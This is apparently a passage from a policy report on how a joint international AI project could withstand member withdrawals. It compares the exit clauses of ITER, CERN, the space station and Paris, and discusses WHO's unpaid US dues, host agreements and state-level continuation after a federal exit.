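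In December 2018, after Britain had given notice to leave the European Union, the EU's top court ruled that Britain could revoke the notice without the other members' consent, as long as the decision was unequivocal and unconditional. EU institutions had argued that the other members should have to agree, because otherwise a state could give notice, bargain for better terms and change its mind if it failed to get them. A joint AI project would face the same risk, but requiring consent could let one unfriendly member block a new government that wanted to stay.

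### Four withdrawal clauses compared

| Agreement | Duration | Earliest notice | When the exit takes effect | What a departing member owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | 35 years, plus up to 10 more | "After this Agreement has been in force for ten years"; never for the host | End of the financial year after the year of notice | Its share of construction, and of decommissioning if it leaves during operation |
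| CERN | No end date | "After this Convention has been in force for seven years" | End of the financial year after the year of notice | No specific exit charge |
| Space station | No end date | "At any time" | After "at least one year's prior written notice" | Terms to be negotiated, with special duties for Canada |
| Paris Agreement | No end date | "After three years" from when it took effect for the member | One year after the UN receives notice | Nothing |

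The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) has the strictest terms. No member could give notice until 24 October 2017, so the minimum term covered all of President Obama's time in office. It now binds only the host. If the financial year is the calendar year, as it is at CERN, a US president who takes office in January 2029 could give notice as late as 31 December 2031, and the withdrawal would take effect on 31 December 2032, 20 days before the presidential term ends.

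A member that leaves ITER still owes its contribution to construction. For the United States that would be about $3.1 billion after 2027, so under the agreement it would save nothing on construction by leaving. This discourages withdrawal but makes default more attractive, because a member that stays and underpays keeps its vote and its access to the results. No court can order it to pay. The agreement provides for consultation and mediation, and for arbitration or another procedure only if both sides agree.

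CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) has stricter rules on non-payment. A member loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current year and the year before combined, and two-thirds of the members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations. Any dispute that CERN's council cannot settle goes to the International Court of Justice unless the states involved choose another method.

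A state leaving CERN might also face a large bill that the withdrawal clause does not mention. The CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners* estimates the laboratory's long-term liabilities at about 7 billion Swiss francs for pensions and 3 billion for health insurance, and says members' contributions must cover them. If so, a member responsible for 10% of the total would owe about 1 billion francs. The association represents the people who would receive the money, and a departing government might well dispute the claim.

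ITER's host can never leave, as the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017) confirms. This protects the other six members, whose equipment stands on French soil. The legal host is Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, not France. Individual countries can still leave Euratom, as Britain did in 2020 when it left the EU. Britain later chose not to rejoin the EU's fusion programme. Euratom's obligation to ITER stayed the same, so Euratom's remaining members bore the loss. The space station agreement likewise keeps Europe's collective obligations unchanged if one European state withdraws.

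The station agreement requires Canada to hand over equipment if it leaves, but does not require this of the United States. The United States must then pay Canada "adequate compensation" for the equipment, according to *Article 28 Withdrawal* (1998), as published by Japan's space agency, JAXA.

### Fixed terms and renewal dates

An agreement with an end date lapses unless its supporters renew it, as does an annual contribution. New START lapsed when its only permitted extension ran out.

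ITER will face this problem in the 2030s. Its agreement runs until October 2042 and normally reserves the last five years for shutting the reactor down. Research would therefore stop in October 2037, about two years before the reactor is now due to be fully operational. The members can add up to ten years, but they must decide unanimously by October 2036. The winner of the 2032 American election will probably be able to block the extension without giving notice of withdrawal, and so will the government of every other member. The members could instead agree with France to shorten the shutdown, or amend the agreement, but an amendment also needs every member's approval.

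The space station agreement has no end date. European governments wanted a formal agreement between states partly because each partner had to spend billions, which required multi-year national commitments, according to *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* (2014). But the agreement made funding subject to each partner's budget process, so the partners have worked towards a series of planned end dates.

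| New planned end date | American decision | Partners' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Congress, October 2010 | Partners followed separately |
| 2024 | Obama, January 2014; Congress, November 2015 | Canada, Russia and Japan in 2015; Europe in December 2016 |
| 2030 | Biden, December 2021; Congress, August 2022 | Japan and Europe in November 2022; Canada in March 2023; Russia in April 2023, but only to 2028 |

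The renewals caused little political trouble in the United States. Congress put each date into a broader law, so supporters did not have to win another separate vote like those of 1993. The last of these laws was mainly about semiconductor subsidies and scientific research. Renewal was harder for the partners. European ministers took almost three years to match Obama's decision because they had to agree on who would pay. Europe covered part of its share of the running costs by building propulsion modules for NASA's Orion spacecraft, so that money was spent in European factories.

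Russia used the renewals to show its anger over sanctions. In 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, a Russian deputy prime minister said that Russia would not keep the station going beyond 2020. The next year Russia agreed to 2024. In July 2022, during the war in Ukraine, the head of its space agency announced that Russia would leave after 2024, but nine months later Russia agreed to stay until 2028.

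The partners continued to run the station together throughout these delays. Their membership did not depend on the renewals, so Russia could postpone its decision, or threaten to leave, and still remain a partner. If the agreement itself had been due to expire in 2020, Russia might have ended the partnership by refusing to sign an extension.

A planned end date still gives a project's opponents a chance to try to end its funding. In February 2018 the Trump administration proposed ending direct federal funding for the International Space Station in 2025, just after the end date then set in American law. Members of Congress from both parties objected, and the station kept its funding.

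Fixed terms can still help a project attract members, as they did in the coffee agreements.

### The World Health Organization's unpaid bill

WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When Congress authorized American membership in 1948, it therefore reserved a right to leave "on a one-year notice", provided that the United States met its financial obligations in full for the organization's "current fiscal year". Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* quotes the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who explained at a 1947 hearing that the purpose was to avoid abruptly upsetting WHO's finances. The other members accepted the condition, which made the United States the only country with a recognised right to leave.

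Trump's 22 January 2025 notice of withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) "would take effect" a year later, according to the United Nations' *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (2025). Fletcher's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (2026) reported that by then the United States owed $260.6 million in dues, half for 2024 and half for 2025. Other accounts put the debt at $270 million to $280 million, although Just Security counted only "at least $133 million". The United States had paid nothing for either year. It has often paid UN bodies late, and the Biden administration left office without paying the 2024 bill. The next administration, which was hostile to the WHO, could therefore withhold twice as much.

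The administration refused to pay. The State Department said that the pandemic had already cost Americans too much, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. A senior health official told ABC News (2026) that WHO's constitution did not oblige the United States to pay before leaving. That answer is weak because Congress set the condition in its 1948 resolution. The Congressional Research Service, in *Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, also read the resolution as requiring payment before an exit could take effect.

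The wording leaves some doubt about the amount. The "current fiscal year" could be the year of notice or the year of exit, and the condition may not cover older debts. But the administration had not paid for 2025 and did not intend to pay for 2026, so it failed the condition on any of these readings.

Congress had set the condition but had not secured the money to meet it. It did not set aside a specific sum for WHO each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. It voted lump sums for broader accounts, and the executive decided how much WHO would get.

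On 22 January 2026 the American secretaries of state and health announced that the United States had left WHO. WHO's executive board avoided the issue in February, when Israel was the only one of its 34 members to comment on the American exit, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). In May a committee of all WHO's members agreed, without debate, to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the dues remained unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, WHO's former legal counsel, said in Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* that this meant WHO still regarded the United States as a member.

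WHO could withhold the United States' voting rights but almost nothing else, and losing those rights means little to a government that says it has already left.

Full payment would not have solved WHO's financial problem either. WHO cut its planned base budget by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. Most American support had historically come from voluntary contributions, which the 1948 condition probably did not cover. An exit payment based only on compulsory dues can therefore fail to cover most of the funding a project loses when a member leaves.

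WHO's refusal to recognise the exit may make it easier for the United States to return. Seven Soviet-bloc states announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving. WHO treated them as inactive members, and when they came back a few years later, it let them pay only a fraction of the dues they owed. A later American president might likewise be able to resume membership without having to join again. But governments thinking of leaving can then expect a discount on unpaid dues if their country ever returns.

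### Why Britain paid

Britain gave notice to leave the EU in March 2017 and left on 31 January 2020. Under the withdrawal agreement, it promised to keep contributing to the EU budget until the end of 2020 and to pay its share of staff pensions and of spending the EU had already committed to. The Treasury first estimated the cost at £35 billion to £39 billion. By the end of 2023 Britain had paid about £24 billion, and the Treasury expected to pay roughly £6 billion more. The payments continued after Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024.

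It was unclear whether Britain had to pay anything. In March 2017 a House of Lords committee concluded that if Britain left without an agreement, it would not be liable for outstanding EU budget commitments. The EU disagreed. It never had to prove its case in court, because it refused to discuss future trade until there had been enough progress on money, citizens' rights and the Irish border. Britain sold nearly half its exports to the EU and wanted time to adjust, so the government had strong reasons to settle. Boris Johnson threatened to withhold the money while campaigning to become prime minister in 2019, but once in office he accepted the financial terms his predecessor had negotiated.

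Britain paid its bill and the United States did not pay its debt to WHO, probably mainly because the EU could refuse Britain something valuable after it left. The Trump administration did not want WHO's services enough to pay for them, and it planned to replace many of them with direct deals with other countries. The size of the debt does not explain the difference, since Britain's bill was more than a hundred times as large. The strength of the legal claim does not explain it either, since WHO could point to an explicit condition that Congress had written.

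The EU also benefited from settling the bill before Britain left, in a new treaty that included arbitration, whereas WHO was still trying to collect after the United States had stopped taking part. These are only two cases, and they differ in many other ways, including how hostile each government was to the organization it was leaving. But they suggest that a joint AI project could collect an exit payment more easily if it held a deposit, or if former members still needed its models or test results.

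### How hard it should be to leave

Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) compares a withdrawal clause to insurance. A state that is unsure how burdensome an agreement will be is more willing to join, or to accept stricter obligations, if it can leave lawfully when things go badly. But members that can leave too easily can do so as soon as an obligation becomes inconvenient, or threaten to leave to get better terms. If leaving is too hard, some states will refuse to join, and others will join and then break the agreement.

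Most treaty negotiators seem to want a lawful way to withdraw. Barbara Koremenos found withdrawal clauses in roughly two-thirds of a random sample of international agreements, though this doesn't show that states would have refused to join without them.

WHO's history supports both of Helfer's warnings about making exit too hard. Its founders deliberately left out a withdrawal clause because they wanted every country to belong, but the US Congress would not authorize American membership without a right to leave. The Soviet-bloc states had no such right and stopped taking part anyway. Argentina announced its departure in 2025. The following year, the other members took note and decided that "no further action at this stage is desirable", according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

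ITER fits this argument less well, because its seven members accepted a ten-year minimum term and a debt they would still owe after leaving. They may have valued the project enough to take the risk. They may also have found the strict exit clause easier to accept because they expected that a member in difficulty could pay late or pay less, as the United States did within months.

As a compromise, CERN's convention lets two-thirds of the members set a minimum period for taking part in a particular programme, but they must also cap the programme's spending for that period. Any participating state can then veto a change to the period or the cap. A government therefore knows the most it can lose while it is unable to leave, and each major new programme can have its own minimum period. Members have otherwise been free to leave since 1961, on one to two years' notice. Only Yugoslavia and Spain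 have done so, and Spain rejoined in 1983.

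## Giving the project its own legal identity and a host agreement

When Spain left CERN at the end of 1968, the laboratory kept its accelerators, staff and contracts. CERN itself, rather than its members, owned the equipment, employed the staff and held the contracts, because its convention gives it legal personality in every member state, as Lawreader's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* records. A joint AI project with international legal personality could also hold its own rights and duties, so it would still own its chips and employ its researchers after a member withdrew.

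### What the organization can do for itself

The ITER agreement, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), lets the ITER Organization make agreements with states and other international bodies. Within each member's territory, the organization can also sign contracts, own and sell property, obtain licences and go to court.

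If the members ran an AI project through one country's research ministry instead of giving it its own legal identity, the ministry would own the chips and employ the engineers. A new government there could close the laboratory by an ordinary administrative decision. The other members could complain, but they would probably have no claim to the equipment.

A separate organization can also give its staff some independence. ITER's staff may not take instructions from any government, and the members have promised not to try to influence them. This protects direct employees better than people on loan from national agencies, whom a new government could stop sending.

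ITER's members are not liable for its debts. That makes joining less risky, but it also means suppliers and employees cannot pursue a departed member for money ITER owes them.

Under the ITER agreement, all members receive licences to the project's inventions and keep them if they withdraw. A joint AI project that copied this rule would let a former member keep using what the project had already developed, and would lose one of its few ways to make that member pay what it owes on leaving.

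Legal personality does not override export controls. The ITER agreement states that it does not require members to transfer equipment or technology contrary to their national export laws. A similar clause would leave an AI project dependent on its members' export licences for new chips.

### The space station's alternative

Under the agreement reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), each space station partner owns the parts it supplies and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals on board. National space agencies do the work, and the partners did not create an organization to own the station.

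If Japan withdrew from the International Space Station, it would still own its laboratory, which is attached to the other partners' modules. The withdrawal article published by JAXA requires Canada to hand over its equipment if it withdraws, but otherwise leaves the terms to negotiation. If the members of an AI project owned parts of a data centre in the same way, a departing member could demand its chips back during a training run.

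This arrangement appeals to governments because they keep control of expensive hardware and do not have to set up a new employer with its own pension scheme. No partner has left the station, so nobody knows how well the rules would work if one did.

### Spain's departure from CERN and its return

Spain joined CERN on 1 January 1961 and soon had trouble paying. At the Spanish government's request, CERN reduced Spain's contributions by 50% in 1964, 35% in 1965 and 20% in 1966, according to CERN's *Spain quits*. Together these reductions were worth about a year's dues. In September 1966 Spain asked for another 35% reduction from 1967 onwards, and CERN's finance committee refused.

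Spain gave notice of withdrawal, then asked CERN to suspend it while officials looked for a way to stay, but they didn't find one. In June 1969 Spain confirmed that it had left, effective 31 December 1968. Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) reports that Spain had said it could not afford its share of a budget growing to pay for a new accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron.

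CERN built the accelerator without Spain and started it up in 1976. By May 1982 Spain had applied to return, and CERN had authorized its director-general and the president of its council to negotiate the conditions. CERN's budget was by then due to stay flat in real terms for four years. Spain became a member again on 1 January 1983, after 14 years away. CERN's *Spain rejoins* credits the return with reviving particle physics there, and Spanish companies later helped build the Large Hadron Collider.

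General Franco ruled Spain both when it joined and when it left, so the exit was not a new government reversing an earlier one's decision. Spain's return is more relevant, because a centrist government applied for readmission and the Socialists who replaced it in December 1982 went ahead with it a month later.

Spain was also far from CERN's largest contributor. Its departure shows that an organization can survive the loss of a smaller member and later readmit it, but CERN has never had to replace funding from a member as important as France or Germany. CERN has otherwise grown, and Slovenia became its 25th member state in June 2025 (CERN, 2025).

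An essay on proposals for a "CERN for AI" from Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that CERN's intergovernmental status, immunities and direct funding by governments make it less vulnerable to political pressure than any national laboratory. This is plausible for decisions about research and staff, but less convincing for money, because Spain asked for and received three years of discounts. The essay also cites CERN's voting system, in which each member has one vote and a simple majority usually decides. This does prevent one hostile government from blocking ordinary business.

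### What a host agreement covers

Legal personality alone does not protect an organization from the courts and police of the country where it is based. In a case that a group of contractors brought against CERN, a Swiss court held that the laboratory's immunity came from its 1955 agreement with Switzerland, not from its legal personality (vLex's *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*). CERN also has a 1965 agreement with France because its site crosses the border.

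ITER's agreement with France appears in the Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008). The agreement's main terms are typical of what a host can offer.

| Subject | What France agreed |
|---|---|
| Premises | French officials need the director-general's consent to enter, except in emergencies and for certain inspections |
| Assets | France may not requisition, confiscate or expropriate them, with narrow exceptions such as enforcing an arbitration award |
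| Taxes | The organization pays no direct taxes on its official activities, and its staff pay no French income tax on their salaries |
| Staff | They need no work or residence permits, and French courts cannot try them for official acts, apart from motoring cases |
| Disputes | Either side can take an unresolved dispute to arbitration |
| Duration | The same as the ITER agreement |

The arbitration clause is stronger than the one in the ITER agreement itself, which requires both sides' consent.

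An annex to the ITER agreement requires the host to provide the site free of charge until the agreement ends, along with water, roads wide enough for the largest components, and a grid connection that can supply 120 megawatts without interruption. The host must also pay for an international school for the children of staff. An AI data centre would depend even more on the promised electricity.

The two agreements also cover the reactor's closure. The ITER Organization will shut the reactor down and hand it to France, together with a fund to pay for dismantling it. If changes in French law have raised the cost of dismantling by then, France must generally pay the difference, so a later French government generally cannot pass the cost of stricter rules on to the other members. The organization pays if the increase comes from its own decisions or from new international standards.

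### Why the host is the hardest member to bind

Most members can harm a project only by withholding future contributions, but the host can also seize or shut down what the others have already paid for. That is a good reason for ITER's rule that its host, unlike the other members, can never withdraw.

The rule binds Euratom but not France, which is not a party to the ITER agreement. The ITER Organization explains that France therefore signed a separate headquarters agreement, which partly makes up for this. If a French government took the country out of Euratom, the headquarters agreement, which has no withdrawal clause, would still bind France.

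The French parliament approved the headquarters agreement by statute in February 2008. Under the French constitution, a treaty approved in this way ranks above ordinary laws, provided that the other side also applies it. A later parliament could not override the agreement in French courts just by passing a conflicting law, whereas the US Congress can override an American treaty that way.

ITER must still obey French law on nuclear safety, public health, licensing, the environment and security, and France kept considerable power to enforce it. If the two sides disagree about whether ITER has complied and cannot settle the matter within a set time, France can impose protective measures and, in urgent cases, order the reactor to stop operating. It can act immediately if the danger is serious and imminent.

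If the host agreement let the government suspend work on security grounds, a government that opposed the joint AI project could misuse that power by declaring the laboratory insecure. The project could go to arbitration, but it might stay closed for months before the arbitrators ruled. Its founders could limit the danger by letting the host suspend work for only a few weeks unless independent inspectors agreed that the risk was real. The host might reasonably object that its own citizens would bear the consequences if the inspectors were wrong.

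No wording in the agreement can stop a host that is prepared to break it, because the host controls the police, the roads and the electricity supply. The other members can only make breaking it more damaging to the host, for example by controlling something the host needs. An AI project would have one advantage over a fusion reactor, because its members could keep copies of its models and code in other countries, although they would still need enough chips there to use them.

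### The United States as host

American law makes it easy both to grant an international organization immunities and to remove them. Under the *International Organizations Immunities Act* (1945), the president designates by executive order which organizations receive them. The president can later limit or withdraw any of these immunities, or revoke the designation, because the organization has abused them "or for any other reason". The Act does not require a vote in Congress or notice to the other members.

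ITER's status in the United States rests on this law. The other six members signed a detailed agreement on ITER's immunities, but the United States did not. Instead, Bush (2007), in *Executive Order 13451*, designated the organization under the 1945 Act. The U.S. Department of Energy's *President Bush Issues Executive Order Designating ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2007) said that this fulfilled American commitments. A later president could revoke the order. That would probably break the ITER agreement, which requires each member to grant the immunities the organization needs, but the damage would be limited because the reactor is in France. Losing immunities would be much more dangerous for an AI project whose only data centre was in Virginia.

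Presidents can act quickly to support international bodies or to leave them. On 16 January 2026 Trump gave these immunities to the Board of Peace, an international body he had launched, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (2026). Nine days earlier he had ordered American withdrawal from 66 other international bodies.

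The immunities are also weaker than those ITER has in France. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the 1945 Act gives international organizations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which generally does not cover commercial activities. A project that bought chips and rented out computing time in the United States might therefore have to defend itself in American courts.

Partners could ask for a host agreement that Congress had approved, either as a ratified treaty or by statute. A later Congress could override either one. A statute would be safer against a president acting alone if it granted the immunities directly and did not make them depend on American membership, because a president might end a treaty's immunities by withdrawing from it but cannot repeal a statute. A statute would also be somewhat easier to get through the Senate.

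A host agreement can limit the effect of a later law, as the agreement for the United Nations headquarters in New York did. Congress approved that agreement by joint resolution in 1947. Forty years later, Congress banned the Palestine Liberation Organization from keeping offices in the United States, and the Justice Department sued to close its mission to the UN. In 1988 a federal judge refused to order the closure because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to override the headquarters agreement. The government did not appeal. The agreement would not have protected the mission if Congress had stated that intention plainly.

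The United States hosts the International Cotton Advisory Committee (ICAC), a small intergovernmental body in Washington, but now wants to leave it. An American delegate was still chairing ICAC's budget subcommittee in June 2025, according to its *584th Meeting of the Standing Committee* (2025). Seven months later, ICAC was on Trump's withdrawal list in the Federal Register. Its rules, published on EUR-Lex, let a member leave on 30 days' notice.

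When Türkiye asked about the American position at a meeting in March 2026, the committee's staff replied that the United States might reconsider. They expected no change to the committee's legal status or immunities (ICAC, 2026). They may be right, but the 1945 Act covers only organizations in which the United States participates. If the committee's immunities depend on that Act, an American exit could remove their basis even if the president never revoked them.

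Money was the more immediate problem. The staff thought it could take 6 to 15 months to stabilise the committee's finances, and they hoped to rely more on sponsors and paid projects. The committee had already suspended several other members for not paying, so the United States was not the only cause. The committee's legal identity lets it keep its name, staff and contracts without the United States, but the remaining members still have to find the money for them.

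## States, cities and donors that carry on after a national exit

After a national government leaves an international project, others in the country may want to continue its share of the work. American states, cities, companies and donors tried this after the federal exits from the Paris Agreement, the UN climate convention and the World Health Organization. They did the most where the work could be split into small parts that needed no federal permission.

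### The climate coalitions

The governors of Washington, New York and California founded the U.S. Climate Alliance in 2017, after President Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. It now has about two dozen governors, whose states and territories hold roughly 55% of the country's population and produce 60% of its economic output, according to the U.S. Climate Alliance (2025). They produce only about 40% of its emissions. Emissions per person are therefore nearly twice as high in the rest of the country, where governors have made no commitments to the Alliance.

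Other coalitions included cities and companies. By August 2018, the "We Are Still In" declaration and two allied networks included 17 states, 540 cities, counties and tribes, and 1,914 businesses and investors, according to America's Pledge (2018), an initiative led by Michael Bloomberg and California's governor, Jerry Brown. Partners in a later coalition, America Is All In, represent about two-thirds of the US population and three-quarters of the US economy, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump abandons America’s allies, Governor Newsom rallies world leaders* (2026).

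These figures are a better measure of support than of control over emissions. Austin, for example, has a target of net-zero emissions by 2040, but the state government writes Texas's energy laws.

Elections can also change a coalition's membership. Louisiana joined the Alliance under a Democratic governor and left after a Republican succeeded him.

### Forecasts and results

America's Pledge published its emissions forecasts for 2025 in September 2018. Its researchers added up the likely effects of state, city and business commitments and put the totals into a model of the whole US economy. *Pathways to 2035* (Zhao, Ordonez Olazabal and colleagues, 2025) used a similar model for the following decade. Bloomberg's foundation paid for both studies. *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (Gaffney and King, 2026) estimated actual emissions in 2025 from energy and economic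 data.

| Scenario | Year | National cut from 2005 levels |
|---|---|---|
| America's Pledge: existing commitments | 2025 | 17% |
| America's Pledge: ten further measures | 2025 | 21% |
| America's Pledge: many more participants | 2025 | 24% |
| **Estimated result** (Gaffney and King) | 2025 | **18%** |
| Zhao and colleagues: existing policies | 2035 | 35% |
| Zhao and colleagues: leading states do much more, others a little | 2035 | 44% |
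| Zhao and colleagues: all states do much more, and federal policy returns after 2028 | 2035 | 56% |

The lowest forecast for 2025 was close to the result, but this is weak evidence of what states and cities achieved. Emissions had already fallen 12% by 2016, before Trump took office. The forecasts also predated the pandemic and assumed no new federal help, but President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement and signed large clean-energy subsidies. The United States missed its original Paris target of a 26 to 28% cut by a wide margin.

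The Alliance's own results look better. Its members had cut emissions 24% below 2005 levels by 2023, compared with 16% elsewhere and 19% nationally. If members had cut only as fast as everyone else, the national figure would have been 16%, so their faster pace added about three percentage points to the national cut. Some of that difference arose before the Alliance existed, and some came from federal policy or from cheap gas replacing coal. States that were already cutting emissions were also more likely to join.

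Studies of a single policy can isolate its effect more clearly. Lessmann and Kramer compared California's emissions after its carbon market began with those of a "synthetic" California, an estimate of what would have happened without the market. Relative to that estimate, power-sector emissions fell by 6% annually, while industrial emissions rose by less than 1%. A state acting alone can therefore cut emissions meaningfully, at least in the electricity sector.

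The forecasts for 2035 should be treated with some caution. Zhao and colleagues start from the top of the range that Rhodium Group, Gaffney and King's firm, expects from current policies, which is a cut of 26 to 35%. Their most ambitious scenario also adds a federal return and much stronger action by reluctant states at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

Alliance members have also pledged much larger cuts than their policies are likely to deliver. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, estimated in *2025 U.S. State Emissions Gaps* (2025) that members would emit 542 million tonnes more in 2030 than they had promised. The gap had grown by 13% since the group's 2023 analysis, largely because Congress repealed federal clean-energy incentives. It generally grew less in states with a legal cap on emissions. If every member met its pledge, the national cut in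 2035 would rise from 28% to 39%.

### Private money and university data

Bloomberg's foundation gave money to the UN climate secretariat during Trump's first term, and in January 2025 Bloomberg promised that the foundation and other donors would cover the American dues again. Governments agreed a core budget of €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027, of which the United States' share is 22%, according to ThePrint. The American share comes to about €9 million a year.

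By the end of August 2026 the foundation had paid $12.05 million, enough to cover a year's American dues. Simon Stiell, who heads the UNFCCC secretariat, had said the foundation would fill the gap in the core budget, according to Table.Media's *UNFCCC budget* (2025). But the secretariat's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) lists the payment as a voluntary contribution, separate from the core budget. Although the money may well pay for the same work, it probably does not reduce what the US government owes. Biden's administration still had to pay $3.3 million in arrears from Trump's first term, even though Bloomberg had contributed throughout.

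Nobody offered to replace the money that the United States had been spending on climate projects in developing countries. This came to around $11 billion in 2024, according to Climate Home News' *After Trump’s pullback, Bloomberg promises to fill US funding gap*, or about 900 times what Bloomberg's foundation paid the secretariat in 2026.

Universities replaced some of the missing information. After the EPA stopped producing the national emissions inventory that the climate convention requires, the University of Maryland released its own on 15 April 2026, the agency's usual publication date (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*). Maine and other states had relied on the federal data for their own reports, and the university worked with the Alliance to fill the gap (Bangor Daily News, 2026).

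The Maryland inventory follows the EPA's methods closely enough to be compared with earlier years. However, *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States* (Desai, Camobreco and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that the inventory is not an official American submission, so it does not meet the country's duty to report. Its quality may also be hard to maintain, because the Trump administration has moved to stop collecting emissions data from large industrial sites and a university cannot require those sites to supply it.

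### What the states joined at the World Health Organization

On 23 January 2026, the day after the federal government announced that it had left WHO, California said it had become the first state to join the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN). Illinois, New York, Colorado, Washington and Hawaii followed, as did New York City.

GOARN is a partnership that WHO set up for more than 300 technical institutions and networks, including laboratories, public health bodies and humanitarian organizations, according to the Hawaiʻi Department of Health's *DOH Joins Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (2026). WHO's full members are countries, so the states that joined GOARN were not taking the country's place in WHO, despite what some headlines suggested. Joining gives a state no vote in WHO's assembly and does not replace the unpaid American dues.

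The practical benefits are still worth having. Network members receive early warnings of outbreaks, training, and help during emergencies, according to the Governor of Washington's *Washington joins the World Health Organization’s Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*. In California, a state health official joins a weekly 5 a.m. call on health emergencies around the world, which federal officials used to attend (WRVO's *As the U.S. bids adieu to the World Health Organization* (2026)).

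### The lawsuit over California's carbon market

US states can make only limited agreements with foreign governments, because the Constitution forbids them to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. Valid federal law also overrides conflicting state law. In 2025, for example, Congress and Trump revoked the federal permission that let California set its own vehicle emission standards, and California sued to keep it.

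The Trump administration tested the limits on foreign agreements in October 2019, when it sued California over its carbon market. California caps total emissions from the businesses the market covers and requires them to hold a tradable permit for each tonne they emit. Under an agreement with the Canadian province of Quebec, businesses in either place can use permits issued by the other.

The federal government argued that the agreement was a treaty, or at least a compact that Congress had not approved, and that California was intruding on foreign policy and foreign commerce. In March 2020 Judge William Shubb rejected the treaty and compact arguments in a *Memorandum and Order* (2020), and in July he ruled for California on the rest.

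The argument that an agreement is a compact requiring Congress's consent matters most for a joint project. Courts have required that consent only for agreements between states that increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. Most experts think the same test applies to agreements with foreign governments, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. In a 1985 banking case, the Supreme Court described some typical signs of a compact, such as a joint regulatory body and limits on each state's freedom to change its own law. California's agreement with Quebec allowed either side to withdraw. Ontario joined their joint carbon market in January 2018 and left that summer, after an election brought in a government opposed to it.

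A US state could make its promise to foreign partners more credible by agreeing to a minimum term, an exit payment and a joint governing body, but these terms would also make the agreement look more like a compact that needs Congress's approval. A looser agreement would be more likely to survive a legal challenge, but the next governor could abandon it more easily.

Government lawyers claimed that California had no right to pursue "an independent foreign policy" on emissions, according to Legal Planet (2020). They said the carbon market weakened Trump's position in seeking a better deal than Paris. LexBlog explains that Shubb agreed that an international carbon market went beyond a state's traditional responsibilities. But he found "no concrete evidence" that it had interfered with any negotiation (quoted in *Court Upholds California’s Coordination with Quebec to Cut Climate Pollution*).

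The ruling gives other states only limited protection. It came from a single trial judge, and no higher court decided the case. A lawyer writing for JD Supra thought the judge was right but was not confident that the Supreme Court would agree. The ruling also rested partly on a lack of evidence. A president could supply some by showing that a foreign government had used a state's agreement to resist an American demand, which would be easier to show for advanced AI than for carbon permits.

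### Why a data centre is harder to continue

A state can cut its emissions without help from other states, and the cuts add up even when few places make them. If states with 40% of American emissions cut theirs by another 10%, national emissions fall by 4%, provided that the polluting activity does not move elsewhere.

A joint AI data centre is different because it needs federal permissions before anyone's contribution is useful. If it were abroad, American companies would need federal licences to send it the most advanced chips. If it used classified information, only the federal government could give American staff the clearance to see that information. A data centre in a friendly US state would still depend on the federal government, because federal rules also govern which foreign researchers can enter the country and work with controlled technology.

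Cost would be another obstacle, though some states can raise large sums. Texas had put about $500 million into the super collider when Congress cancelled it. That was less than 5% of the expected cost, and Texas could not finish the machine alone.

### What universities, companies and states could supply

A shared institute for testing AI models would be much easier to keep going. Universities could contribute test methods, data and researchers, as Maryland did when it took over the emissions inventory. American export rules generally exempt research meant for publication, so much of this work could continue without a licence.

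Companies could let the institute test their models remotely, without sending the models abroad. This would depend on their goodwill, and a company with large federal contracts might hesitate to help a project that the president had just left. A state could try to pass a law requiring such tests, but Congress could override that law.

States have considerable authority over electricity supply and building rules, so they could offer a project a site, electricity and quick approvals. They could also pay for staff at their public universities. Donors could cover a modest payroll. The €9 million a year that the United States owes the climate secretariat would pay for 60 people at €150,000 each.

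State officials can also keep up diplomatic contact, although they cannot vote or commit the country. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that at the UN climate summit in November 2026, California signed a memorandum of understanding with Portugal, and American politicians promised the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility". The Marshall Islands' environment minister, Jess Gasper Jr., still looked to the United States for leadership but said state and local decisions could make a major difference.

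California could join GOARN quickly because the network already existed and its partners were technical institutions rather than countries. If the founders of a joint AI project wanted American universities and state agencies to stay after a federal exit, they could create a similar class of technical partner at the start. They would have to limit those partners to work that needed no export licence or security clearance, since otherwise the partners would be forced to leave along with the federal government.

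## Whether it is legitimate to bind future governments

Minimum terms, exit payments and domestic contracts help a project survive a government that wants to leave. But that government may have won an election by promising to leave, so these protections also limit what voters can achieve. They are forms of entrenchment, which makes a decision harder than usual for later governments to undo.

According to the democratic objection to entrenchment, a government's commitment lacks legitimacy if later voters cannot readily undo it. The objection assumes that legitimate political power rests on the consent of the people who live under it now, and that voters at a later election never consented to what an earlier government promised.

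### Jefferson's 19 years and Madison's reply

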